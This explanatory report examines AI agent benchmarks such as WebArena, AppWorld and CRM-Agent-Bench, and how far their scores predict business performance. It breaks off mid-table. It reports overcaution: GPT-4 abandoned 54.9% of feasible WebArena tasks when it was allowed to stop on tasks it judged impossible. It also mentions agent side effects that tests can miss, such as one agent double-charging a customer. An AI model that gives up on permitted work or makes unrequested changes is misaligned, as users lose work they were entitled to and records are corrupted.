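# General Agent Benchmarks, Business Readiness and Domain Regression Suites

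## What do AppWorld and WebArena test, and how well do agents do on them?

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it take actions over many steps, such as clicking in a browser or calling an API (application programming interface, a set of commands that one program uses to operate another). Businesses are considering agents for work that people now do at a computer, such as answering support requests, updating records and pulling figures from reporting systems. The first evidence they see about an agent is often its score on a public test. Two of the most widely cited tests are WebArena, where the agent uses websites, and AppWorld, where it mostly writes code that calls the APIs of everyday apps.

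WebArena and AppWorld are general benchmarks, which are public sets of tasks that cover many everyday applications and are used to compare agents. Each task is a test case, consisting of a request, a fixed starting state, the tools allowed and a rule for deciding pass or fail. The pass rate is the share of test cases that an agent passes, averaged over runs if there are several. An agent's harness is everything around the model: prompts, tools, memory, control logic and retry rules. An agent version is one fixed combination of model, harness, tools and settings, and changing any of them makes a new version. A regression occurs when a new agent version fails at something that an earlier version did correctly.

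### WebArena

To choose the sites for *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) sorted about 200 examples from their own browser histories into categories and kept the four most prominent: online shopping, discussion forums, collaborative software development and content management. For each category, they built a working site from open-source software and filled it with data from a real counterpart. The four sites are a shop, a Reddit-like forum, a copy of GitLab (a site where programmers store and review code) and the administration side of an online shop. *WebArena* also includes a map, a calculator, a scratchpad and reference works such as Wikipedia.

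The sites all run on the researcher's own machines, and a script resets them to the same starting state. Live websites would be even more realistic, but they change without notice and block automated visitors, so two agents tested a month apart would not face the same task.

WebArena has 812 tasks. *WebOperator* (2025), a paper on search methods for web agents, counts 187 that concern the shop, 182 the shop's administration, 180 GitLab, 109 the map and 106 the forum, plus 48 that need more than one site. The agent works as a user who is already logged in and has a history. In the first version of their paper, Zhou and colleagues describe a shopper with more than 35 orders over two years and a shop owner who can read and change everything.

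The tasks come from 241 templates, with about 3.3 tasks per template. A template is a request with blanks. For example, "Create a {site1} account identical to my {site2} one" becomes one task when the blanks are filled with Reddit and GitLab, and another when they are filled with GitLab and the shop. Similar tasks from the same template can differ a good deal in practice. Zhou and colleagues give the example of "Fork metaseq", which means copying one code repository, and "Fork all repos from Facebook", which takes many more steps.

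How the grading works depends on what the request calls for. Some tasks want an answer in words, and here the code compares the agent's answer with a reference answer in one of three ways:

- An exact match, for answers with a standard form. The customer with the most cancellations is "Samantha Jones", and nothing else passes.
- A check that the answer contains certain strings, such as a name and an email address, whatever the wording around them.
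- A judgement by a language model (GPT-4 in the published version) on whether two answers mean the same thing, so that "2h58min" and "2:58" both count.

Other tasks require the agent to reach a certain page or change something on a site. Small programs check these tasks by finding the relevant content, through a database query, an API call or JavaScript, and testing whether it has the required properties.

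One of the forum tasks is to post a question asking "whether I need a car in NYC". The agent has to find the New York forum, open the form for a new post, write the question and submit it, by any route it chooses. At each step, it receives the current page and replies with one action, such as a click. In the designers' own experiments, the page was a text outline with numbered links and buttons. When the agent stops, the grading code opens the latest post and passes the task if the address contains "/f/nyc" and the text contains "a car in NYC". A question posted in the wrong forum therefore fails, as does one that the agent wrote but never submitted. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) documents cases where such rules misjudged runs on a subset of 165 tasks.

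A small share of the tasks is deliberately impossible. For example, the shop's website gives no telephone number, so the only correct response to a request for one is that the task cannot be done.

For a human comparison, WebArena gave five computer science graduate students one task from each of 170 templates. The students completed 78.24% of the tasks, taking an average of 110 seconds per task. Half of their failures came from misreading the request, giving an incomplete answer or leaving the work half done. The result is a useful but limited reference point, since it covers only a sample of the tasks and comes from students rather than professional online shop administrators.

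### AppWorld

AppWorld uses APIs instead of web pages. It simulates nine everyday apps, including versions of Amazon, Spotify and the payment service Venmo, and fills them with data on the digital activity of about 100 fictional people. *AppWorld Normal*, a leaderboard page from the HAL project at Princeton, lists 457 APIs. The test tasks are split into a normal set and a harder challenge set.

*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), an extension co-written by the lead author of the original AppWorld paper, describes how tasks are built. Every task belongs to a scenario, the equivalent of a WebArena template, such as "Buy me {color} shirt in {size} size on Amazon". Each scenario has a program with three parts. The first sets up the starting state by picking the fictional user, filling in the blanks and altering a copy of the database so that the request makes sense. The second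 contains the tests that decide pass or fail. The third is a worked solution in code, which must pass those tests before the task goes into the benchmark, so every task is known to be solvable.

The tests are unit tests, small programs that each check one condition. They compare the database before and after the agent's work to check that every expected change was made and that nothing else changed. For the shirt, the expected change would be a new order for the right product in the right colour and size. An agent that stopped at the shopping cart would fail because the order would be missing. An agent that placed the order twice, or also cancelled an older order, would fail because of the extra change. The tests do not check the steps in between, so an agent can reach the goal in any way.

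This is a stricter standard than the forum check above, which looks only at the latest post. But it depends on the test writers anticipating the damage an agent might do. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) audits 48 AppWorld tasks for harmful changes that the tests might miss.

AppWorld has two scores. Task goal completion (TGC) is the percentage of tasks in which the agent passed every test, and scenario goal completion (SGC) is the percentage of scenarios in which it passed every task. Suppose a scenario has three tasks, one for a red shirt in medium, one for a blue shirt in large and one for a green shirt in small. If the agent passes only the first two, its TGC is 67% and its SGC is 0%. If it also passes all three tasks in a second scenario, its TGC rises to 83% (five of six tasks) and its SGC to 50% (one of two scenarios). SGC can't exceed TGC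 when all scenarios have the same number of tasks. SGC measures whether an agent still succeeds when the details of a request change. It doesn't measure whether the agent succeeds again when it repeats the identical task.

### The course of the scores on WebArena

In 2023, the best agent that Zhou and colleagues tested, which used GPT-4, passed 14.41% of the tasks. An earlier version passed 11.70%. The only difference was that the earlier version's prompt told the model to stop if it believed the task was impossible, and GPT-4 gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks.

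Removing the line raised the agent's overall pass rate, but success on the impossible tasks fell from 77.78% to 44.44%. The new version did not turn down some requests that the first version had correctly refused. The overall score doesn't show this regression.

Later systems scored much higher. The first row below comes from Zhou and colleagues, and the rest come from a leaderboard run by Steel.dev, which sells browser tools for agents. All scores use WebArena's original grading.

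| Reported | Agent | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 with a simple prompt | 14.41% |
| April 2024 | SteP | 33.5% |
| August 2024 | Jace.AI | 57.1% |
| January 2025 | OpenAI Operator | 58.1% |
| February 2025 | IBM CUGA | 61.7% |
| October 2025 | Claude Code with GBOX tools | 68.0% |
| January 2026 | OpAgent | 71.6% |
| February 2026 | WebTactix | 74.3% |

*From Benchmarks to Business Impact* (Shlomov, Oved and colleagues, 2025) describes taking the IBM agent from this benchmark into a recruitment business. The top score, from WebTactix, is slightly too high to compare with the others because its developers left out 13 tasks without a result and divided its 594 passes by 799. Over all 812 tasks, the rate is 73.2%. By either figure, the best agents are close to the students' 78.24%, but progress has slowed. Agents gained about six points between October 2025 and February 2026, compared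 with more than twenty in the four months after April 2024.

The scores in the table reflect the harness as well as the model. The same leaderboard has several entries for the May 2024 release of GPT-4o. It scored 13.05% with a basic prompt, 19.2% in a harness that searches through alternative sequences of actions, 23.5% in ServiceNow's BrowserGym, and 37.2% in WebPilot, nearly triple the score with the basic prompt. A WebArena score therefore applies to a specific agent version, and a buyer who gets the same model in a different harness has no particular reason to expect the same result.

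Most scores from late 2026 are on WebArena-Verified, an audited release that keeps the 812 tasks and repairs the grading. They shouldn't be compared directly with scores on the original WebArena, because a change in grading can change a score even if the agent behaves the same. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), from the company Shanghai Qiji Zhifeng, has the widest recent comparison. The company's NorthCUA-Pro passed 73.9% of the tasks, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 71.6% each, Claude Fable 5 71.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 70.3% and Gemini 4 Argon 65.8%. NorthCUA-Nano, which the company trained for computer use, passed 67.2% with only 9 billion parameters.

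These models are very different, but their scores are within about eight points of one another. The gap between types of task is much larger. NorthCUA-Pro passed 583 of the 764 tasks that stay on one site (76.3%) and 17 of the 48 that cross between sites (35.4%). Agents still do poorly at carrying information from one application to another, which is a large part of office work, but this has little effect on the total score because only 48 of the 812 tasks test it.

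*WebArena-Pro* (2026), a newer benchmark, uses different tasks from WebArena, so scores on the two aren't directly comparable. The best agents on it, Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, both score 62.3%.

### The course of the scores on AppWorld

AppWorld's early results come from 2024 models. On the normal set, the best agent using GPT-4o reached a TGC of 48.8%. Three other agents using the same GPT-4o release scored between 32.1% and 44.6%, so the harness mattered here as well. *AppWorld Challenge* reports that the best GPT-4o agent reached 30.2% on the harder set.

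Scores have risen steeply since then, although the record is patchier than WebArena's. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AppWorld* page, which draws on the benchmark's public leaderboard, lists GPT-4.1 at 62% and Qwen3-14B at 73% on 521 tasks, without separating normal from challenge tasks. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model probably beat GPT-4.1 because of training or a harness fitted to this kind of task, more than because of general ability. For the normal set, Wizwand's *Agentic Tool-use on AppWorld Normal*, which tracks published results, lists twenty entries from April 2026, ranging from 76.2% to 89.3%. It reports only TGC.

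Both scores are available for GPT-5.5, which Chen and colleagues ran on the original AppWorld tasks that their extension builds on. Those tasks come from 34 scenarios in the challenge set, and GPT-5.5's percentages correspond to 87 of 102 tasks and 24 of 34 scenarios. For comparison, the last column in the table below gives the SGC that would result if each of a scenario's three tasks passed or failed independently, which is the TGC cubed (for example, 0.488³ = 0.116).

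| Agent's model and task set | TGC | SGC | SGC if tasks were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, normal | 48.8% | 32.1% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o, challenge | 30.2% | 13.0% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.5, 34 challenge scenarios | 85.3% | 70.6% | 62.1% |

The actual SGC is higher than the calculated one in every row, so an agent that can complete one variant of a scenario is more likely than average to complete the others. But agents still often complete some variants of a scenario and fail others. GPT-5.5 failed about one task in seven, and those failures were spread across three in ten scenarios. GPT-4 was also uneven in 2023. WebArena (Zhou et al.) reports that it passed every task in only four of the 61 templates examined.

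### What the designers set out to measure

Zhou and colleagues designed WebArena in response to problems with existing test environments. Some of these were toy versions of real sites. Others consisted of stored pages, so an agent could go only where the person collecting the data had already been. Many graded an agent by comparing its actions with a reference sequence, which penalises agents that reach the goal another way. The designers wanted a "highly realistic" and "reproducible" environment, and they wanted to grade whether the result achieves the goal, which they called functional correctness. They aimed to measure agents "on tasks that human users care about in a fair and consistent manner" and to track progress over time.

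The designers wanted a broad range of tasks, so they told the people writing the requests to be creative. Because common tasks such as opening an account come to mind too easily, the writers were also told to add constraints that would make each request more unusual, such as making the Reddit account identical to the GitLab one. This is a sensible way to test the range of an agent's abilities, but the mix of tasks doesn't reflect how often people do them, and the designers didn't intend it to.

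AppWorld tests "complex day-to-day autonomous agent tasks". Chen and colleagues define "autonomous" to mean that the instruction and the starting state together contain everything the agent needs, so it never has to go back to the user. Their AppWorld-UL benchmark tests the other case with 516 tasks in which the request is ambiguous, turns out to be impossible or needs the user's approval partway through. To pass, the agent must complete the task and ask the user every necessary question. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, at 48.6%. GPT-5.5 passed 41.8%, but it completed 78.1% when the researchers put the user's answers into the prompt from the start.

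## How much does a high score tell a business about its own workflow?

A company that chooses an agent by its WebArena or AppWorld score assumes that the score is accurate, that it applies to the agent the company will run, and that success on the benchmark's tasks carries over to the company's own work. Audits suggest that the scores are accurate to within several points. But companies usually run agents that differ from the ones with published scores, and rankings only sometimes carry over to new kinds of work.

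### Errors in the grading

Automatic grading can mark correct work as wrong (a false fail) or incorrect work as right (a false pass). Auditors have found both errors in WebArena.

The most thorough audit is *WebArena Verified*, which produced the repaired release used for most recent scores. The auditors reviewed all 812 tasks, clarified ambiguous requests and corrected checks that didn't match the request. They replaced the original substring matching with comparisons that recognise types of data, so "Jan" and "January" count as the same month. For tasks that change something on a site, the new grading checks for the change in the backend (the server and database behind the pages).

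These repairs reduced false fails by about 11% on the one baseline agent the auditors tested. The effect on other agents could be larger or smaller, because it depends on how often an agent gives a correct answer in a form the old checks rejected.

Task 10 is an example of a repair. It asks for the full address of every US international airport within 60 km of Niagara Falls by road. ServiceNow's *Data Schema Changes* explains that agents understood "full address" differently, which made their answers hard to grade consistently. One agent on the leaderboard wrote a sentence naming Buffalo-Niagara International Airport, with its street, town, county, state, postcode and country. The repaired task asks for each airport's name, state and zip code in separate fields, and the grading code compares the fields. ServiceNow's example answer in this format lists both the Buffalo airport and Niagara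 Falls International, so the earlier answer is incomplete regardless of its wording, because it names only one of them.

Other repairs remove false passes. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* describes an agent that is asked to look up data but misunderstands and only opens the right page. The original grading passed this run because it checked only which page the agent had reached. Under the new grading, the agent must also state what kind of task it performed and whether it succeeded, so the run fails. But an agent that does the work correctly and labels it wrongly also fails, and a business may not care about the label.

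Even scores on the repaired release can come from different sets of tasks. *Web$hell* (2026), a paper on an interface for web agents, reports results on 789 tasks because its authors couldn't download the Wikipedia material that the other 23 need. The release's "Hard" subset has 137 tasks in the audit's abstract and 258 in ServiceNow's documentation.

In two 2026 audits, people checked runs that automatic grading had failed. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, reviewers checked every failed run by GPT 5.5 in four set-ups, which differed in harness and step limit. They overturned between 9 and 14 failures per set-up, out of 165 tasks, which raised the pass rate by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. In the best set-up, it rose from 30.9% to 38.2%.

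Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, sampled 150 failed runs from five benchmarks. Two language models reviewed every run, and two groups of people independently reviewed 104, including all those on which the models disagreed. Of the 23 WebArena runs, 5 had been wrongly marked as failures. In one of them, the agent had correctly listed the five posts, out of the top ten in a books forum, that recommended a single book. The reviewers found no wrong verdicts among 24 failures on WorkArena, a benchmark of tasks in ServiceNow's business software, where the grading code inspects records and fields.

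The samples are small, so the 95% intervals for the share of wrong failures are wide, running from about 10% to 42% on WebArena and from zero to 14% on WorkArena. Still, the result fits the repairs above, since checking a record doesn't depend on how an agent words its answer.

Both audits looked only at failures, so they could only raise scores. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) also looked for false passes. Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist covers task validity and outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. Outcome validity means that the grading passes a run if and only if the agent completed the task. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, seven had flaws in task validity and seven had flaws in outcome validity.

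Zhu and colleagues found that WebArena's original grading overestimated agents' performance by 1.4% to 5.2%. One task asked how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport, and the correct answer was 63 minutes. The agent gave 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, 53 in total, and the language model acting as judge passed it. The judge also accepted empty replies on the impossible tasks, so an agent that did nothing could pass about 4.4% of the benchmark. In the airline part of τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks, more than the 35% passed by an agent using GPT-4o.

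On WebArena, false passes and false fails partly cancel out, and each changes the score by single digits. A lead of two or three points is therefore weak evidence that one agent is better than another. But errors of this size can't make a poor agent look like a good one, so if an agent with a high WebArena score does badly at a company's work, grading errors are probably not the cause.

### Model and harness together

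As the spread of GPT-4o's scores on WebArena showed, a score measures a model and its harness together. The audit of WebArena-Lite measured the effect of a single harness change by running a small model, Qwen3.5 9B, on all 165 tasks with and without an added memory module, with a limit of 25 steps. After each action, the module compares what happened on the page with what the agent intended. It then updates a written record of facts found, progress, obstacles and next steps, which goes into the next prompt. With the module, the pass rate rose from 13.9% to 18.8%, or from 23 tasks to 31.

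GPT 5.5 also received a written guide for most tasks, describing useful routes through the site, required fields and points to check. This is similar to a company giving an agent its procedures. At 25 steps, the corrected number of passes rose from 57 to 63. With the guide, the agent passed 20 tasks it had failed without it, but failed 14 it had passed, so the net gain of six could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

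The harness made a much larger difference in *Towards Effective GenAI Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Shu, Das and colleagues, 2024), a report from Amazon's cloud business. The report compared a single agent that had every tool with a team in which a supervisor agent divided the work among specialists. Each specialist had instructions and, in most cases, tools for its own part. The comparison used 30 simulated scenarios in each of three areas, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model in every role.

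| Area | Single agent | Supervisor and specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 60% | 90% |
| Mortgage financing | 80% | 90% |
| Software development | 53% | 90% |

The single agent chose the wrong tool or made up input values more often than the team did. The comparison may favour the team somewhat, because the researchers wrote the pass conditions for the team and then reworded them for the single agent. Even so, a buyer who knew only that both systems ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not have predicted the gap.

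*OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2027) compared two ways for agents to reach their tools and found that neither was always better. In one version, the agent sees the full list of functions. In the other, it searches for the function it needs. Among 50 pairings of model and harness, the search version scored higher in 30, lower in 19 and the same in one. A buyer therefore can't rely on knowing which version was used to decide whether to adjust a published score up or down.

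Kapoor et al. (2026) report in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that a higher reasoning effort setting, which makes a model work through a problem at greater length, surprisingly reduced accuracy in most of their runs.

Most companies will connect a model to their own systems, with their own instructions and permissions, so they won't be running the version of the agent that was tested. A buyer can at least ask the vendor which model, harness and settings produced the published score, and which of them will change in the product.

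### Whether rankings carry over

Even if a company could run the exact agent version that earned the score, it would still need to know whether the best agents on the benchmark are also the best at its own work. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) calls this predictive validity and defines it as the correlation between agents' rankings on the tasks used to compare them and their rankings on other tasks.

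The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 when two rankings are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For n agents with no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between an agent's two ranks. The table below ranks five imaginary agents on a benchmark and on two workflows.

| Agent | Benchmark | Workflow A | Workflow B |
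|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Q | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| R | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| S | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| T | 5 | 4 | 4 |

For workflow A, the squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The benchmark's top two agents are still the top two. For workflow B, the squared differences add up to 14, so ρ = 0.3. The benchmark's winner comes third, and its fourth-placed agent comes second.

Exgentic (Bandel et al., 2026) compared agents across six benchmarks. Patel and colleagues report that the rank correlations between these benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. Depending on the pair, an agent's rank on one benchmark predicts its rank on the other well or barely at all. A company can't tell in advance how well a benchmark would predict agents' ranking on its own workflow.

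Patel and colleagues propose three tests of whether a ranking carries over, from mild to severe:

- **Held-out scenarios.** Rank the agents on some of a benchmark's tasks and check the ranking on a random sample of the rest.
- **A new type of task.** Leave out a whole category. For example, rank the agents on problems with industrial chillers and test them on hydraulic pumps.
- **Changed wording.** Rephrase the requests, rename the equipment or add irrelevant details.

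A company's workflow usually differs from WebArena at least as much as pumps differ from chillers, so a good result on held-out scenarios wouldn't be enough to show how well an agent would handle that workflow. Patel and colleagues regard correlations below 0.85 as a sign that rankings don't carry over well enough. They say the evidence for their position is still limited, though it includes an industrial-maintenance competition in which hidden tasks changed the order of the teams.

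A business's conditions may differ from the benchmark's even when the tasks are the same. In *WAREX*, Kara et al. simulated common website failures on WebArena and two other benchmarks, and success rates fell significantly.

Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, tested models on routine office work. The company Kamiwaza AI built the test, KAMI, from 19 question templates about handling files, searching text, processing spreadsheet data and querying databases. An easier question might ask for the total sales in a customer database, and a harder one for several such figures. Each template has 30 versions with random values, so a model can't pass by memorising the answers. Most models took the whole test eight times, for a total of 4,560 questions each.

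Roig tested 35 model configurations and concluded that traditional benchmark rankings "poorly predict practical agentic performance". For example, Llama 4 and Qwen 3 models didn't always beat the older generations they replaced. The result is a useful warning but limited evidence about WebArena. Many of the traditional benchmarks Roig criticises consist of fixed questions and don't require the model to act. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and almost all have openly available weights. The only commercial model was Claude 3.5 Haiku.

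### One benchmark, nine kinds of business work

The best recent evidence comes from *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), a benchmark from the software company Salesforce. CRM stands for customer relationship management, the records and processes a company uses to deal with its customers. The benchmark has 555 tasks in nine areas of business. In each task, the agent talks to a simulated customer and works in a simulated company system.

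To pass, an agent must meet every condition set for the task. The conditions can cover the agent's actions and their order, what it tells the customer, the final state of the records, and things it must not do. In one run, the agent gave the right response and took the right actions in the right order but charged a customer's $15.50 purchase twice. The mistake showed up in grading because the customer had 310 loyalty points instead of 155.

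Sixteen systems took the test. The table shows six of them, with the best score in each column in bold.

| System | All 555 tasks | Customer support (125) | Retail (95) | Travel (93) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | **83.6%** | 63.2% | **91.6%** | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 82.7% | 65.6% | 88.4% | 78.5% |
| Inkling Small | 79.6% | 56.8% | 84.2% | **83.9%** |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 78.7% | **68.0%** | 71.6% | 77.4% |
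| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 64.3% | 41.6% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 64.3% | 32.0% | 81.1% | 71.0% |

Muse Glimmer 30B ranked 12th overall but first in customer support. In a single run, it passed 85 of the 125 customer support tasks, against 82 for Claude Opus 5 and 79 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. When Banerjee and colleagues repeated the whole test, Gemini passed 480 tasks in each of two later rounds, but 30 individual tasks switched between pass and fail. A lead of three tasks could easily disappear in another run.

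Muse Glimmer's result in retail is harder to attribute to chance. It passed 68 of 95 tasks, 19 fewer than Gemini, and only one of the sixteen systems did worse. Nemotron and GPT-4.1 Nano, the two systems at the bottom of the table, have identical overall scores, but Nemotron passed 12 more customer support tasks and 7 fewer retail tasks.

In the published results, performance in the other eight areas was a very good guide to performance in customer support for fifteen of the sixteen systems, but a poor one for Muse Glimmer. The rank correlation between passes in those eight areas and passes in customer support is about 0.73 across all sixteen systems and about 0.93 without Muse Glimmer.

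A ranking is more likely to carry over among the benchmark's nine areas than from the benchmark to a company's own workflow. The nine areas share the same harness, simulated customer and style of grading, and a company's workflow would probably differ in all three.

A ranking also doesn't show how well the agents do in absolute terms. All sixteen systems scored lower in customer support than overall. Their average there was 56.35%, almost 21 points below travel, the next hardest area. A company that chose Gemini for its overall score of 83.6% and used it for customer support would have one of the best systems available, but the system would still fail more than a third of the tasks.

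### How far enterprise tasks remain unsolved

*Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) collected results for 745 agents on 30 benchmarks, which it sorted into five groups. Agents have largely solved the function-calling group and are improving fastest at programming. Enterprise workflows, which include office, legal and clinical work, remain the hardest group.

Some of that difficulty may come from how the benchmarks score tasks. The legal benchmark in the group, HarveyAI-Lab, has about 60 checks per task, and an agent must pass all of them. If an agent passed each check 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete fewer than 5% of the tasks (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). A lawyer might still find much of the work that failed usable. Krsteski and colleagues warn that this kind of scoring can put the success rate near zero even when an agent passes many checks.

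The comparison between groups is also uneven. To measure progress, Krsteski and colleagues average the best result that any agent has achieved on each task. Four of the seven enterprise benchmarks have results from only five agents, while SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, has results from 192. The best result on a task is likely to be higher when more agents have attempted it. Enterprise work may well be harder for agents, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

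OfficePrism gives a clearer view because every system gets the same 420 tasks. Each task stays within one business function, such as finance, procurement or human resources, in a simulated company of 75 employees. A typical request, written in Chinese, is to turn on an out-of-office message for the head of the design department. The agent must first find the department, its head and that person's main email account. To pass, it must give the right response and leave the database in the right state.

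Liu and colleagues tested 124 combinations of model, harness and tool interface. Pass rates ranged from 22.6% to 76.4%, with a median of 67.9%. Every combination did best on the simplest tasks, which consist of a single direct request. All but two did better on tasks where one step depends on the result of an earlier one than on tasks that combine several complications, such as conditions, filtering and checking the result afterwards. None of the tasks required the agent to coordinate between departments.

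*Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) tests that coordination with 11 specialised agents in six departments, each with its own permissions. The agents had particular trouble delegating work, passing on context and finishing a workflow.

### The 37% gap between laboratory and production

People discussing this problem often cite a 37% gap between an agent's performance in the laboratory and in production. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehta, 2025) credits the figure to research from Amazon. The cited paper is the one by Shu and colleagues described above, although Mehta's reference list has the wrong authors.

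The 37-point difference that Shu and colleagues report is between a team of agents (90%) and a single agent (53%) in software development. Both results come from simulated scenarios, in which language models played the user and produced the tools' responses. The source doesn't support the claim that scores fall 37 points in production, and the figure is not a sound basis for predicting how an agent will do in a business.

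Mehta's own experiment is more relevant. Fifteen people who lead AI deployments rated how ready six agents were for use, based on results from 40 tasks each. The agents' success on the tasks correlated only 0.41 with these ratings. This correlation shows how closely task success matches expert opinion, though Mehta presents it as evidence about production success.

A single figure for the gap would have limited use even if it were sound, because the gap varies with the type of work. On CRM-Agent-Bench, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 20 points below its overall score in customer support and 8 points above it in retail.

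### What general scores are good for

General scores agree with one another to a fair extent. Krsteski and colleagues calculated capability scores from their collection and compared them with an index that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. The rank correlation was 0.84. This is evidence that some agents are generally stronger than others, but both measures are broad averages and neither tests a particular company's workflow.

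A correlation of 0.84 or 0.85 between two different benchmarks is also better than it may look, because it is close to the correlation between repeated runs of a single benchmark. When Banerjee and colleagues ran the same sixteen systems on the same 555 tasks three times, the correlations between rounds ranged from 0.869 to 0.934. Several systems have such close scores that small changes reorder them.

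General scores are most useful for ruling agents out. Of the sixteen systems in CRM-Agent-Bench, the three that scored lowest in the eight areas other than customer support also scored lowest in customer support, where they passed between 32% and 43% of the tasks. A company looking for a support agent could have ruled out those three from the free public scores, saving the time and money needed to test them on its own work.

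A shortlist based on overall scores can leave out a specialist. A company that kept only the top eight systems would have excluded Muse Glimmer, the best at customer support. But it would have kept Claude Opus 5, which passed only three fewer of the 125 support tasks. The overall score wouldn't help the company choose among those eight, which are within three points of one another. It would still have to find out which of its own support requests each one fails.

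## What does a business need that a task-completion score leaves out?

A pass rate usually comes from giving an agent one attempt at each test case, on software that works perfectly, and grading mainly whether it finished. A company that hands a workflow to an agent also needs to know whether the agent will succeed again on the same request, cope when a page fails to load, and follow the company's rules, and how much of its work people will have to check. Researchers have a measure for each of these, and agents often do much worse on them than their pass rates suggest, although some of the most striking figures come from old or weak agents.

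### Consistency

Suppose an agent passes 90% of a company's test cases, and the company receives 1,000 similar requests a month. The company should expect about 100 failures a month, but how it can handle them depends heavily on their pattern. If the agent always fails on one kind of request, such as refunds for orders paid with two cards, the company can send those requests to a person. If the agent fails one time in ten on every kind of request, the company can't single out a group to hold back, so someone has to check everything.

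*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a measure that separates these two agents. The measure, pass^k, is the probability that an agent passes the same test case in all of k independent attempts, averaged over the test cases. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits programming, where a developer can run several attempts through a test and keep the one that works, but a customer service agent usually gets one chance with each customer.

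To estimate pass^k, researchers run each test case n times, where n is at least k, and count the passes, c. The estimate for that test case is

C(c,k) / C(n,k),

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. In other words, it is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run passed. With 9 passes in 10 runs, there are 45 possible pairs of runs and 36 of them contain only passes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.8. There are also 45 possible groups of eight, but only 9 of them leave out the failed run, so the estimate of pass^8 is 0.2.

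Raising the observed pass rate to the power k gives results that are too high on average. With a single run per test case, for example, the observed rate for each case is either 0 or 1, and raising it to any power leaves it unchanged. The calculation would then give the ordinary pass rate and make every agent look perfectly consistent.

An agent with a 90% chance of passing each attempt has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of passing eight times in a row, a measure called pass^8. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and every test case is equally difficult. Real test cases vary in difficulty, so agents with the same average pass rate can have very different pass^8 scores.

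| Chance of passing each test case | Pass rate | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on every case | 90% | 43% |
| 100% on half the cases, 80% on the other half | 90% | 58% |
| 100% on nine cases in ten, 0% on the tenth | 90% | 90% |

If runs are independent, an agent that averages 90% will, on average, succeed in all eight runs of a task at least 43% of the time. But runs may not be independent. If a company makes all eight in one afternoon, while the model provider's service is working well, the agent may look more consistent than it would over a month.

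In 2024, the best agent Yao and colleagues tested, which used GPT-4o, passed 61.2% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of passing the same task on all eight attempts (pass^8) was below 25%. If every task had been equally difficult, pass^8 would have been about 2% (0.612⁸), so the agent's failures were concentrated in the harder tasks. Some of the variation between attempts came from the simulated customer, a language model that worded the same request differently in each conversation, as real customers do.

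In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) tested whether newer models are more consistent. They ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each task. The tasks were 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that an earlier audit had found free of errors, and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves browsing and handling files. They scored the agents on twelve measures, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

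Their measure of consistent outcomes is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that passed. A task scores 1 if the agent passes all five runs or fails all five, 0.36 if it passes four, and 0.04 if it passes three. An agent that fails every run of every task therefore scores 1, whereas its pass^k would be 0, so a buyer has to read this measure together with the pass rate.

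Consistency was low for all 15 models. An overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more from run to run. The time and money that agents spent on the same task also varied widely, especially on GAIA, which makes a workflow harder to budget for.

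These results cover two benchmarks with one harness each, and the newest models tested were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which newer releases have since overtaken. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, each with an original and three variants that need the same skill but change details such as the names, the order of the clauses or the layout of the picture.

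The researchers ran 18 models six times on each question. Their strictest measure is the probability that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on a single attempt but averaged 85.8% on this measure. The table shows those five and Claude Opus 5.5.

| Model | One attempt | Same question, four times | Four variants, four times each |
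|---|---|---|---|
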